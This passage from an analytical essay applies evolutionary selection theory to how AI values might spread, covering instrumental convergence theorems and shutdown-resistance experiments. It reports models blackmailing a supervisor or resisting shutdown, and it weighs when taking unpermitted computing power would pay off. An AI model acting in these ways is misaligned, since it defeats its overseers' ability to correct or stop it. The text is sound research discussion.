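The tidiness calculation also ignores luck, which biologists call drift. Luck can spread a value that lowers fitness or eliminate one that raises it. In the Moran process, a standard model of drift, one agent copies itself at each step and a randomly chosen agent disappears. Suppose tidy agents again start as half the population, and each is 1% less likely than an untidy agent to make the next copy. Tidy agents still1 replace all the untidy ones 47% of the time in a population of 20, but less than 1% of the time in a population of 1,000. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs luck only if the population size multiplied by the difference in fitness is well above 1.

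New values are especially likely to disappear by chance. If a value starts in one of 1,000 agents and gives its holders a 1% advantage, it still dies out about 99% of the time.

The population size in these calculations is the number of things that selection keeps or discards separately. If a company decides only whether to keep a model, a million sessions with that model count as one. There may be millions of prompts in use but only a few dozen leading models, so a value with a small advantage that would reliably spread among prompts could easily die out among models.

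A value that dies out may also return. *Persistence, Thresholds, and Trait Composition in a Regulated Mutation-Selection Model* (2026) simulates a population with two traits, one of which raises the death rate. In one simulation, the harmful trait vanished and then reappeared through copying errors. Something similar could happen in AI, since each model that developers train from scratch may pick up from human writing a value that selection had removed from earlier models.

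The payoff from a value may also depend on how common the value is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. For example, trading agents that prefer neglected markets might have a 3% advantage when they are rare, but lose 0.1 percentage points of it for every percentage point they gain in the population. The advantage disappears when they make up 30% of the population. Their share grows below that level and shrinks above it, so selection keeps both the agents with this preference and those without it.

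By contrast, a preference for a particular data format benefits an agent only if enough other agents use the format. Suppose the preference lowers an agent's payoff by 1% when almost nobody shares it, and each percentage point of popularity adds 0.05 points to that payoff. The preference then dies out if its starting share is below 20% and takes over if its starting share is above 20%. Training data could determine the outcome by setting the starting share, even if selection alone caused every change afterwards.

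A value can also spread while it shrinks the population. Suppose agents that bombard customers with offers always grow one percentage point faster than agents that don't, but each one drives some customers away from all agents. The population might grow by 4% per generation when no agent does this and shrink by 5% when they all do. The replicator equation would still predict that bombarding customers takes over, because it tracks only each type's share of the population, not the population's size.

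### Traits that travel together

Selection on one trait often changes others that share a cause with it. In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to measure selection on several traits at once. The equation associated with their work is

Δ**z** = **Gβ**

where Δ**z** lists the change in each trait's average. **G** is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each inherited trait varies and how closely the traits vary together. **β** is the selection gradient, which gives the effect of each trait on fitness when the other traits stay fixed.

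Suppose the traits are the length and the accuracy of an agent's answers. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, since agents that write out their working make fewer mistakes. The environment penalises length with a gradient of −0.5 and ignores accuracy. The traits then change as follows:

- Length: (1 × −0.5) + (0.8 × 0) = −0.5
- Accuracy: (0.8 × −0.5) + (1 × 0) = −0.4

Accuracy falls almost as far as length, although it has no effect on fitness. It would stay steady only if its own selection gradient were 0.4, and length would then fall by only 0.18. An observer who looked only at which agents survived might conclude that accuracy lowers fitness, since the less accurate agents did better. The selection gradient avoids that mistake by separating a trait's own effect on fitness from the effects of traits correlated with it.

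The same thing can happen in a single network. Frank shows that an equation of this form still holds as a population narrows to one set of parameters. The gradient becomes the slope that training follows, and another matrix replaces the covariances. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* gives an equation in which each answer's growth similarly depends on the rewards that other answers earn, weighted by how closely the answers are linked. A value could therefore become common just because the network produces it with some of the same mechanisms as a rewarded skill.

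### A market that bred wrong answers

Pilgrim and colleagues tested selection on correlated traits with language model agents that did arithmetic. In each problem, an agent multiplied two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracted one product from the other. The researchers did ten runs in each of three conditions, with 20 agents and 25 rounds per run. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each problem. New agents inherited only these prompts.

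In the two market conditions, each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents lost 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, they paid no penalty for mistakes but paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt, and the model made a replacement by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The neutral control had no money. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen agents. No agent knew the rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could plan how to succeed.

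| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Under these rules, an agent in the accuracy market had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and prompts in that market came to include "Double-check your calculations". An agent in the token market broke even at 100 tokens per answer, which left little room to work through a problem. Prompts in that market came to include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

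Accuracy correlated with token use at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and at 0.78 within the neutral control. The control had no selection, so the correlation came from the model. A researcher who measured it there could have predicted that a charge for tokens would reduce accuracy.

The neutral control also improved, from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it may reflect a copying bias towards careful instructions. If so, selection explains only part of the gain in the accuracy market, which ended 27 points above the control. The token market ended 57 points below the control, so selection there outweighed any such bias. Selection may not explain the longer answers in the accuracy market at all, since their length did not differ significantly from the control's.

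Many lineages also died out by luck alone. In the control runs, random replacement eliminated an average of about 13 of the 20 founding lineages. Selection in the token market was far more severe, and in eight of its ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

Selection clearly changed the agents' behaviour, but not necessarily their values. The researchers measured one behaviour on one kind of task, and an agent that does arithmetic without showing its working may not prefer brevity elsewhere. They chose arithmetic because they already knew that longer working makes answers more accurate, and they adjusted the rewording instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. The agents never traded or communicated with one another, and no condition selected for both accuracy and low token cost. Real buyers would often consider both, and many would drop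 an agent that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result applies best where customers know how much they are charged but can't check the answers.

### Why selection shapes attitudes to risk

Fitness often depends on luck, and selection can then favour some attitudes to risk over others. In an evolutionary model that Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published in 2011, the favoured attitude depends on whether each copy's luck is independent or all copies have the same luck.

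Suppose a cautious lineage grows 1.5-fold in every generation, while a bold one gambles each generation, with even chances of tripling or halving. If each of the bold lineage's many copies draws separately, about half win in any generation, and the lineage grows by the ordinary average of 3 and 0.5, which is 1.75. It then outgrows the cautious lineage. If all the copies win or lose together, the whole lineage triples or halves at once. One tripling and one halving give 1.5-fold growth over two generations, or about 1.22-fold per generation (the geometric mean of 3 and 0.5), which is slower than the cautious lineage.

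| Lineage | Typical growth per generation | Typical growth over ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.5-fold | 58-fold |
| Bold, separate luck | 1.75-fold | 269-fold |
| Bold, shared luck | 1.22-fold | 8-fold |

Selection favours boldness about risks that copies face separately and caution about risks they share. AI copies probably share more risks than animals do, because copies of one network have the same security flaws and often the same operator, and a single court order could shut them all down.

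Even with shared luck, the best strategy includes some gambling. If a quarter of the copies gamble and the rest play safe, the lineage grows about 1.53-fold per generation, and after a hundred generations it is nearly eight times as large as a fully cautious lineage. Selection on lineages can therefore favour a mixture of attitudes that would look inconsistent in a single agent.

These results apply to the long run. Over a short period, lineages that gamble and get lucky may dominate. After ten generations, a bold lineage with shared luck has a 17% chance of being ahead of the cautious one. If 20 such lineages gamble independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one is ahead at that point. After a hundred generations, a given bold lineage has only about a 1% chance of being ahead. If advanced AI spread through the economy within a few generations, the most common systems might be those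 whose developers took reckless risks and were lucky.

### Selection between a task and a rule

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply this framework to AI agents whose task conflicts with a rule of conduct. An assistant might have to choose, for example, between sending a confidential document and withholding it. In each generation the environment rewards either the task or the rule, and it rewards the same one for every copy. A copy that made the rewarded choice leaves *m* copies, and any other copy leaves none. If the environment rewards the task with probability *p* and a share *f* of the copies chooses it, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

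log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

A lineage grows fastest in the long run when *f*, the share of its copies that choose the task, equals *p*, the probability that the environment rewards the task. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule. Each copy then makes the rewarded choice only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a copy that always chooses the task. But a lineage whose copies all chose the task would disappear the first time the environment rewarded the rule. Mixing helps because all the copies face the same draw. If each copy faced its own independent draw, always choosing the task would be best, and if the draw were shared half the time, the best share of copies choosing the task would be 88%.

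An agent that cares only about its task does best in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. But Brennan and colleagues calculate that its lineage would last an average of 1.6 generations in a simulated human environment with 144 kinds of situation. Success in a sandbox is therefore poor evidence that an agent's values would survive elsewhere.

An agent with fixed weights for the task and the rule avoids extinction, but as the task becomes more valuable, the probability that the agent breaks the rule approaches 1, even in situations where people never reward it for doing so. A third kind of agent counts how often people rewarded the task in each situation and chooses the task about that often. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of learning "socialization". After 20,000 generations in the same environment, the gap between this agent's growth and the ideal was one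 fifteenth of the gap for the agent with the best fixed weights.

Socialization can wear off. Suppose an agent has learned from 1,000 cases that people never reward breaking a rule, and then enters a sandbox where breaking it is always rewarded. The agent needs another 1,000 cases before it breaks the rule at least half the time, but it will probably break it at least once within the first 37. An agent that gives much more weight to recent cases may switch to breaking the rule after about seven, however long its earlier experience. A built-in prohibition would never wear off. However, if people wanted an exception in 5% of cases, a lineage that never made one would die out after about 20 cases on average.

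Experiments with small neural networks suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning does not produce this kind of hedging. Networks that learned to predict which choice people would reward, and kept training on their whole history, came close to the ideal mixture. Networks trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, moved towards always making whichever choice people rewarded more often. That maximises a single copy's reward, but it would destroy a lineage whose copies all succeed or fail together. Training could therefore give agents an attitude to risk that later selection among their copies would remove.

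Behaviour matches reward exactly only if an unrewarded copy leaves no offspring. If a copy that refuses a rewarded task can still leave some offspring, always following a rule may be best, even where people occasionally reward breaking it. The model also excludes agents that deceive their evaluators or ask for clarification before they choose. The conduct that agents learn depends on what people reward, but the need to hedge against shared risks arises whatever the environment rewards.

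### What an estimate needs

Estimating whether a value will spread requires the inputs below. Researchers can measure most of them in controlled experiments with current systems, but most are unknown for AGI.

| Input | Present systems | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| How common the value is at the start | Behavioural tests can estimate it | Unknown, since it depends on future data and training methods |
| How the value affects fitness | Experiments can fix the rules and count copies | Unknown, since nobody knows what will decide which systems last |
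| Bias in copying | A control group without selection reveals it | Unknown, especially if systems design their successors |
| Links with other traits | Comparing variants of one model reveals them | Unknown, and may differ between designs |
| Population size and length of a generation | Release histories give a rough idea for models | Unknown, from a few systems to billions of agents |
| Effect of the value's popularity on its payoff | Experiments can vary the starting share | Unknown |
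| How far copies share one fate | Largely, for copies of one model | Probably largely, as long as they share a network or an operator |

Researchers have begun to make some of these measurements. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The inputs to the calculation also interact. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a motivation that is very rare at first can still dominate if training is diverse enough.

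A mistake about the size of a fitness difference is less serious than a mistake about its direction. If tidiness lowered its holders' fitness by 0.1% instead of 1%, it would take 4,600 generations instead of 460 to fall to 1% of the population, but it would still decline in a large population with accurate copying. If it raised their fitness slightly, it would spread. Forecasts about AGI are therefore most credible for values that would help their holders in almost any environment, and the usual candidates are survival, resources and power.

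## Survival, resources and power as means to other goals

A robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels can work out that it should keep running, because it can't deliver any once someone switches it off.

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, all as means to their goals. He was arguing against the idea that an AI with harmless goals would itself be harmless.

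Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom accepts the idea but finds the word misleading, because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns because not filing would interfere with much else that they want, but few would say they have a drive to do so.

In 2012, Bostrom listed five means that would help achieve a very wide range of goals and gave reasons why each might not be worth having.

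| Means | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | The agent can keep working towards its goal | A copy with the same goal could do the work instead |
| Keeping the same goals | The agent's future self will keep working for what it wants now | Others would trust the agent more if it changed its goals |
| Greater intelligence and knowledge | The agent makes better decisions | Reliable advice is available, or learning costs too much |
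| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same inputs | Development costs more than it gains |
| More resources | The agent can build, compute and defend more | Rivals already hold them, or the agent can't use them cheaply |

A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, so Bostrom considers preserving goals more fundamental than survival for such agents. More intelligence isn't always useful either. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

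The argument that agents would seek resources also applies to goals that look modest. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use spare resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would keep checking as long as doing so had no downside and it had no better use for the resources.

### Useful does not mean worth pursuing

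The weak form of instrumental convergence is the claim that means such as survival and resources would increase an agent's chances of success, whichever of a wide range of goals it has. The strong form adds that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from the weak form to the strong form in a single sentence.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that it is a mistake to infer that an agent will pursue something from the fact that it would help with many goals. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow is not trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on the time and resources the attempt would take, the chance of success and the alternatives. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart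 of milk as soon as possible would work against that goal if it stopped to accumulate computing power.

The gap can be wide. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of finishing its task, and extra computing power would raise this to 90%. The weak thesis is true of this agent. But if it takes the computing power without permission, there is a 30% chance that its operators will notice and shut it down, in which case it will certainly fail. Its chance of success would fall to 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Taking the computing power improves its chances only if the risk of shutdown is below about 11%.

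A common reply is that a superintelligent agent would face few downsides in acquiring power. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there are few is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is only partly right, because the risk of detection in the example depends on skill as well as desires, and a more skilful agent would run a smaller risk. Greater ability therefore narrows the gap between the weak thesis and the strong one, but doesn't close it for agents with other objections to taking power.

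*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) distinguishes a still stronger claim, that agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. For comparison, most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe need this stronger claim, but the strong thesis is enough to predict which values will appear in advanced AI.

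### Three goals in four

The strong thesis is easier to defend if power-seeking turns out to be the best plan for most goals. Suppose an agent must choose between door A, which leads to a single outcome, and door B, which lets it pick any one of three others. If we don't know what the agent wants and treat each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite, there is a three in four chance that the favourite is behind door B.

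If door A stands for shutdown and door B for staying on, three quarters of the possible goals are best achieved by staying on, although none of them need include survival. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes instead of three, the proportion would be 99%.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **No outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite.** If training made shutdown ten times as likely as each of the others, 10 agents in 13, or 77%, would choose door A.
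- **The agent cares only about where it ends up.** It doesn't mind the delay behind door B, and it has no objection to disobeying someone who told it to take door A.
- **The agent is patient.** If it cared only about the next moment, it would compare door A with the room behind door B, and the odds would be even.
- **The outcomes are counted in the right way.** Someone who described the three outcomes behind door B as one outcome, "staying on", would also get even odds.

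*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of counting into a general theory. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The agent's actions determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns each state a reward, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal agent always acts to maximize its total discounted reward.

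They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent does not control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, and E is the average over reward functions.

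Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state has no exits, so the agent receives the same reward forever, and the state's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can stay in either of two states and move freely between them, it can settle in the better one, so each state's POWER is 2/3. From the room behind door B, the agent can choose among three permanent outcomes, so the room's POWER is 3/4.

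### What the theorems prove

Any state, including shutdown, can be the best one under some reward function. Turner and colleagues therefore ask what happens when the same rewards are shuffled among the states. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go through door B, where it can reach any of three other outcomes. If it values shutdown at 3 and the other outcomes at 2, 1 and 0, it chooses shutdown. But there are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the highest value goes to an outcome behind door B, so the agent chooses the door.

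The theorems extend this result to much larger environments. One state offers at least as many options as another if its options include a copy of the other's once the states are relabelled. Turner and colleagues prove that the state with more options then has at least as much POWER under most shuffles, whatever the discount rate. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of options is optimal under most shuffles, as long as the agent can't reach either set by another action. "Most" here means that at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

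In many models, shutdown is a single state with no exits, while staying on leads to many others. Optimal agents in these models therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

Turner's informal account, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, applies the idea to tic-tac-toe. The agent cares only about which final board it reaches, and each board is equally likely to be its favourite. In one position, a single move keeps the game going and leaves five final boards to choose from, while each of the other moves ends the game at once. Continuing is best for 50% of goals, and each of the other moves for 10%.

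The same account includes a case where keeping options open isn't the best plan for most goals. In a small environment with rewards skewed towards high values, and at a particular discount rate, about 91% of goals favoured a state with no later choices over one with a later choice. This happened because a single state was more likely to have a very high reward than an average over several states.

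In May 2023 Turner added a note calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorems describe agents that perfectly maximise a reward function, which Turner now considers a very unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. Reward can also leave an agent with a habit, as the example of the promise-keeping agent showed. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and considered decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. This makes the mathematics more relevant to trained systems, but a forecaster still has to know which goals training tends to produce.

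### Random desires and Russian roulette

Gallow tests the strong thesis on its supporters' own terms by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia is no more likely to desire one outcome than another, strong likes are as probable as strong dislikes, and Sia's desire for one outcome is independent of its desire for any other. Sia may also care about how an outcome came about.

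On these assumptions, if Sia makes a one-off choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if one of them would destroy Sia. But Gallow finds three biases, which appear when there are more than two acts or when one choice leads to another.

Sia, Gallow's hypothetical AI with randomly chosen desires, is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible results is an average of likes and dislikes, so it is rarely extreme. An act with one certain result is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's example, three acts have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen. This tendency doesn't obviously favour survival or self-improvement, since a newly enhanced or highly disruptive agent may make the future less predictable.

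Sia is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, at least in simple cases. Suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, and changing its desires would make it choose *a*. There are three possible results: *a* with its current desires, *b* with its current desires, and *a* with changed desires. If Sia keeps its desires, it can have whichever of the first two it now likes better. So if each result is equally likely to be the best, keeping its desires leads to the best one two times in three. Gallow therefore considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

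The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the same offer will recur for many days, Sia will probably wait. Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues about this bias, but they disagree over whether it amounts to a preference for survival.

Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. A bias towards more choices can therefore lead an agent to risk its life.

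The example depends on treating every way of surviving as a separate outcome, so that Sia's desire to be safe after one round is unrelated to its desire to be safe after five. An agent that wanted to deliver parcels would care very little how many rounds it had played and would take the safe option. Gallow's result is therefore a poor forecast for agents with ordinary jobs. It is still a fair objection to the claim that random goals would produce a desire for survival, because goals like parcel delivery are not random in Gallow's sense.

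### Where power is most tempting

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends more of the thesis. Tarsney also starts from random goals but assumes less about them. He assumes that swapping two outcomes in a set of preferences doesn't change how probable that set is, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, where a result may be a mixture of outcomes with different probabilities.

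If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to choose it. If its range of options is wider in every direction, almost every agent will choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent can usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. This argument treats doing nothing while alive as equivalent to being dead, which is why Tarsney reaches a different answer from Gallow.

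Real choices are seldom this simple. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto would let it rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. The boost would let it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

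| What the agent wants | Chance of success with the veto | Chance of success with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| To get one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, and one that is hard to please prefers the boost. Judging which gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, therefore requires knowing something about what agents want.

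This problem matters less when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Agents with almost any goal would prefer absolute power to a weaker position, and would find nearly absolute power nearly as attractive. The earlier calculation shows how much risk an agent might accept to gain such power if a failed attempt would leave the agent with no chance of success.

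| Chance of success now | Chance of success with more power | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 11% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% |

The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of a very capable agent that has poor prospects under current arrangements and few effective rivals. It predicts much less about an agent among many others of similar strength, where a bid for power is risky and closes off other options. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. For example, if everyone in a group of friends will accept whatever pizza any of them suggests, each friend has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

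Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and notes that some might be averse to seeking power. But the thesis is worrying even if power-seeking isn't certain. Tarsney thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should be more than enough to cause concern.

### Training and the number of bad options

Thorstad objects that shuffling an agent's values gives little evidence of how the agent will behave. Someone who helps an old lady across the street values helping her far more than robbing her. Swapping those two values would produce a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would allow further swaps that produce many more hypothetical criminals. These possible swaps don't make the helper more likely to commit a crime, because the helper's values came from learning rather than a shuffle.

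Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to manipulate by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most shuffles favour going there. In the example with two doors, splitting the outcome behind door A into nine idle states would put nine of the twelve outcomes there, so three quarters of goals would favour door A. Either adding idle states is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents want.

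This is the most damaging objection to the theorems as forecasts. It does not weaken the ordinary argument for survival, since the parcel robot still can't deliver anything when it is off. That argument depends on what the goal is, and it works for any goal that takes time and needs the agent's own help.

Thorstad is less persuasive about how well training will work. Developers have often rewarded the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that language models understand human instructions much better than such simple agents do, and reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an immoral plan when someone describes it, but not what a more capable agent would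 do during a long task.

### Agents that want more than one thing

Many arguments for instrumental convergence give the agent a single goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that real agents may have many goals, and a means to one can frustrate another. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 points and complying with a request to stop at 15. It does better by stopping, even though staying on would help it finish. If it valued compliance at only 5 points, it would resist. Instrumental convergence doesn't determine how much the agent values either goal.

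The same issue affects a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, Thornley proves that an agent will try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down can change the agent's preference. A dog that finds something disgusting prefers to eat it, but may prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. Similarly, a request could give an AI evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an AI that cares about human wishes would also have a reason to comply.

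Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training in the mathematics. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. These functions can differ in any way in new situations, and most of them favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because agents generalise. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

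These replies work only if the agent has learned to care enough about human wishes. Training data and human ratings may well produce such a preference, but the agent's willingness to stop then depends on that training, while almost any unfinished task gives it a reason to keep running.

Training agents not to care how long they operate can reduce their performance. Thorstad describes an experimental method for doing this. In one small grid world, an ordinary agent presses a button that extends its run and collects both available coins, while an agent trained with this method presses the button only about half the time. Developers and customers who judged the agents by the coins they collected would keep the ordinary agent, so competition could eliminate agents trained this way even if the method works.

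### Do current models resist shutdown?

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems resist shutdown. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad discusses, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experiment shows that a model can take hostile action to avoid shutdown, but it is hard to estimate from a single dramatic scenario how often models would do so elsewhere.

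Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on thirteen leading models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, it learned that the next time it ran the command, a script would run to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

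How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told more clearly to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. Its rate was 2% when this instruction took priority over all others.

A team at Google DeepMind tried further clarifications with three leading models. The models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers explained that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. They also stopped when the researchers said the reason for the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable system.

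That last result is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive, which should have made the model resist more when it learned that it faced permanent deletion. Instrumental reasoning could explain the result if the model expected its replacement to finish the work, but the model may also have simply obeyed a clear request. The initial resistance may also have been a habit of finishing tasks, since developers reward models for finishing them and the original instructions contained no order to stop.

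These experiments do not show that resistance to shutdown is independent of training data. The researchers varied the instructions, which changed what the models had reason to do, but nobody varied the training data while keeping the task the same. Comparing Grok 4 with the other models doesn't isolate the effect of training data either, because the companies used different data, rewards and designs.

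A better experiment would give models trained on very different texts long tasks that they could finish only by staying on, and similar tasks that another system could finish for them. If all the models resisted shutdown only in the first kind of task, that would be strong evidence that the usefulness of staying on can by itself produce resistance to shutdown.

### A preference that depends on the job

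Instrumental convergence predicts how an agent will behave if it can plan, has a goal some way in the future and has no stronger reason to stop. The agent should resist shutdown more when it has more work left to do, and less when resistance is riskier. It should stop resisting once the goal is complete or a better-placed successor with the same goal is ready to take over. It should seek resources when they are easy to get and useful for its task, but not when acquiring them would only delay it. It should usually protect its goals, perhaps more consistently than it protects any particular copy of itself.

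These predictions depend much less on training data than most claims about AI values. The data can determine whether an agent has long-term goals, whether it notices that shutdown would interfere with them, and whether it cares more about obeying people than about achieving them, but the data doesn't have to give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

The instrumental convergence thesis takes an agent's terminal values as given and describes which means would serve them. It does not predict the terminal values themselves, so an agent could protect itself for years without valuing survival for its own sake. Such an agent would agree to be replaced by a system that was certain to do its job better. If it refused, it would want something that instrumental convergence cannot explain.

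## Survival and copying as ends in themselves

An agent that refused to let a better successor replace it might value its own survival, but it isn't obvious what survival means for software. An animal dies with its only body, whereas a company can stop a program, restart it from a file, alter it, or run it in a thousand places at once.

### A thousand copies and one deletion

Suppose an agent can start a thousand copies of itself if it then deletes the original. Whether it does so depends on what it wants to preserve. It might care about the running instance, which is one process with its current memories, or about its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. It might also care about its goal, such as getting parcels delivered, or about its lineage, meaning all its descendants, however much they change.

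| What the agent wants to persist | Run 1,000 exact copies, delete the original | Run 1,000 copies retrained for other goals, delete the original | Store the weights in an archive and never run them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running instance | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The weights | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| The goal | Accepts if the copies serve the goal better | Refuses | Refuses, unless something else will do the work |
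| The lineage | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

Selection would rarely favour attachment to a running instance. An agent that takes the first offer leaves 1,000 successors. If it could keep the original as well, it would leave 1,001, a gain of 0.1%. If protecting the original meant making even two fewer copies, it would leave 999 and fall behind. The biologist Lamont Cole made a similar calculation in 1954. In his simple model, an annual plant that produced one extra seed would spread as fast as a plant that lived forever. A program can make extra copies more easily than a plant can make extra seeds.

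It is less clear whether selection would favor attachment to exact weights. A lineage that rejected all retraining would lose to rivals that improved, but selection favors exact copying where most changes do harm. In one experiment in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, 100 tiny models wrote out the programs that trained their offspring. The share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations, although accuracy brought no reward except more working descendants. In another experiment, models copied their weights directly, with mutations. Twelve populations independently evolved a change that disabled the line of code responsible for mutation. Their weights then passed unaltered from parent to child, so they could no longer adapt.

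Copying can also preserve one part of a system and lose another. In the same paper, Arend Hintze had a small commercial-style language model train a child model on its own output. The child reproduced the self-copying program almost perfectly, but its lead over random guessing on tests of knowledge and reasoning was only about a third of its parent's. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. An agent that cared about its knowledge or its goal would therefore have a reason to keep its descendants from evolving, since they might keep multiplying long after they had stopped resembling it.

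### Why evolved creatures want proxies

Wanting a large lineage comes closest to wanting fitness itself, but evolved creatures almost never want fitness. Instead, they want food, warmth, sex and the safety of their young. Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for the mechanisms behind such wants, because they stand in for natural selection. Pain, for example, makes an animal pull back before an injury kills it.

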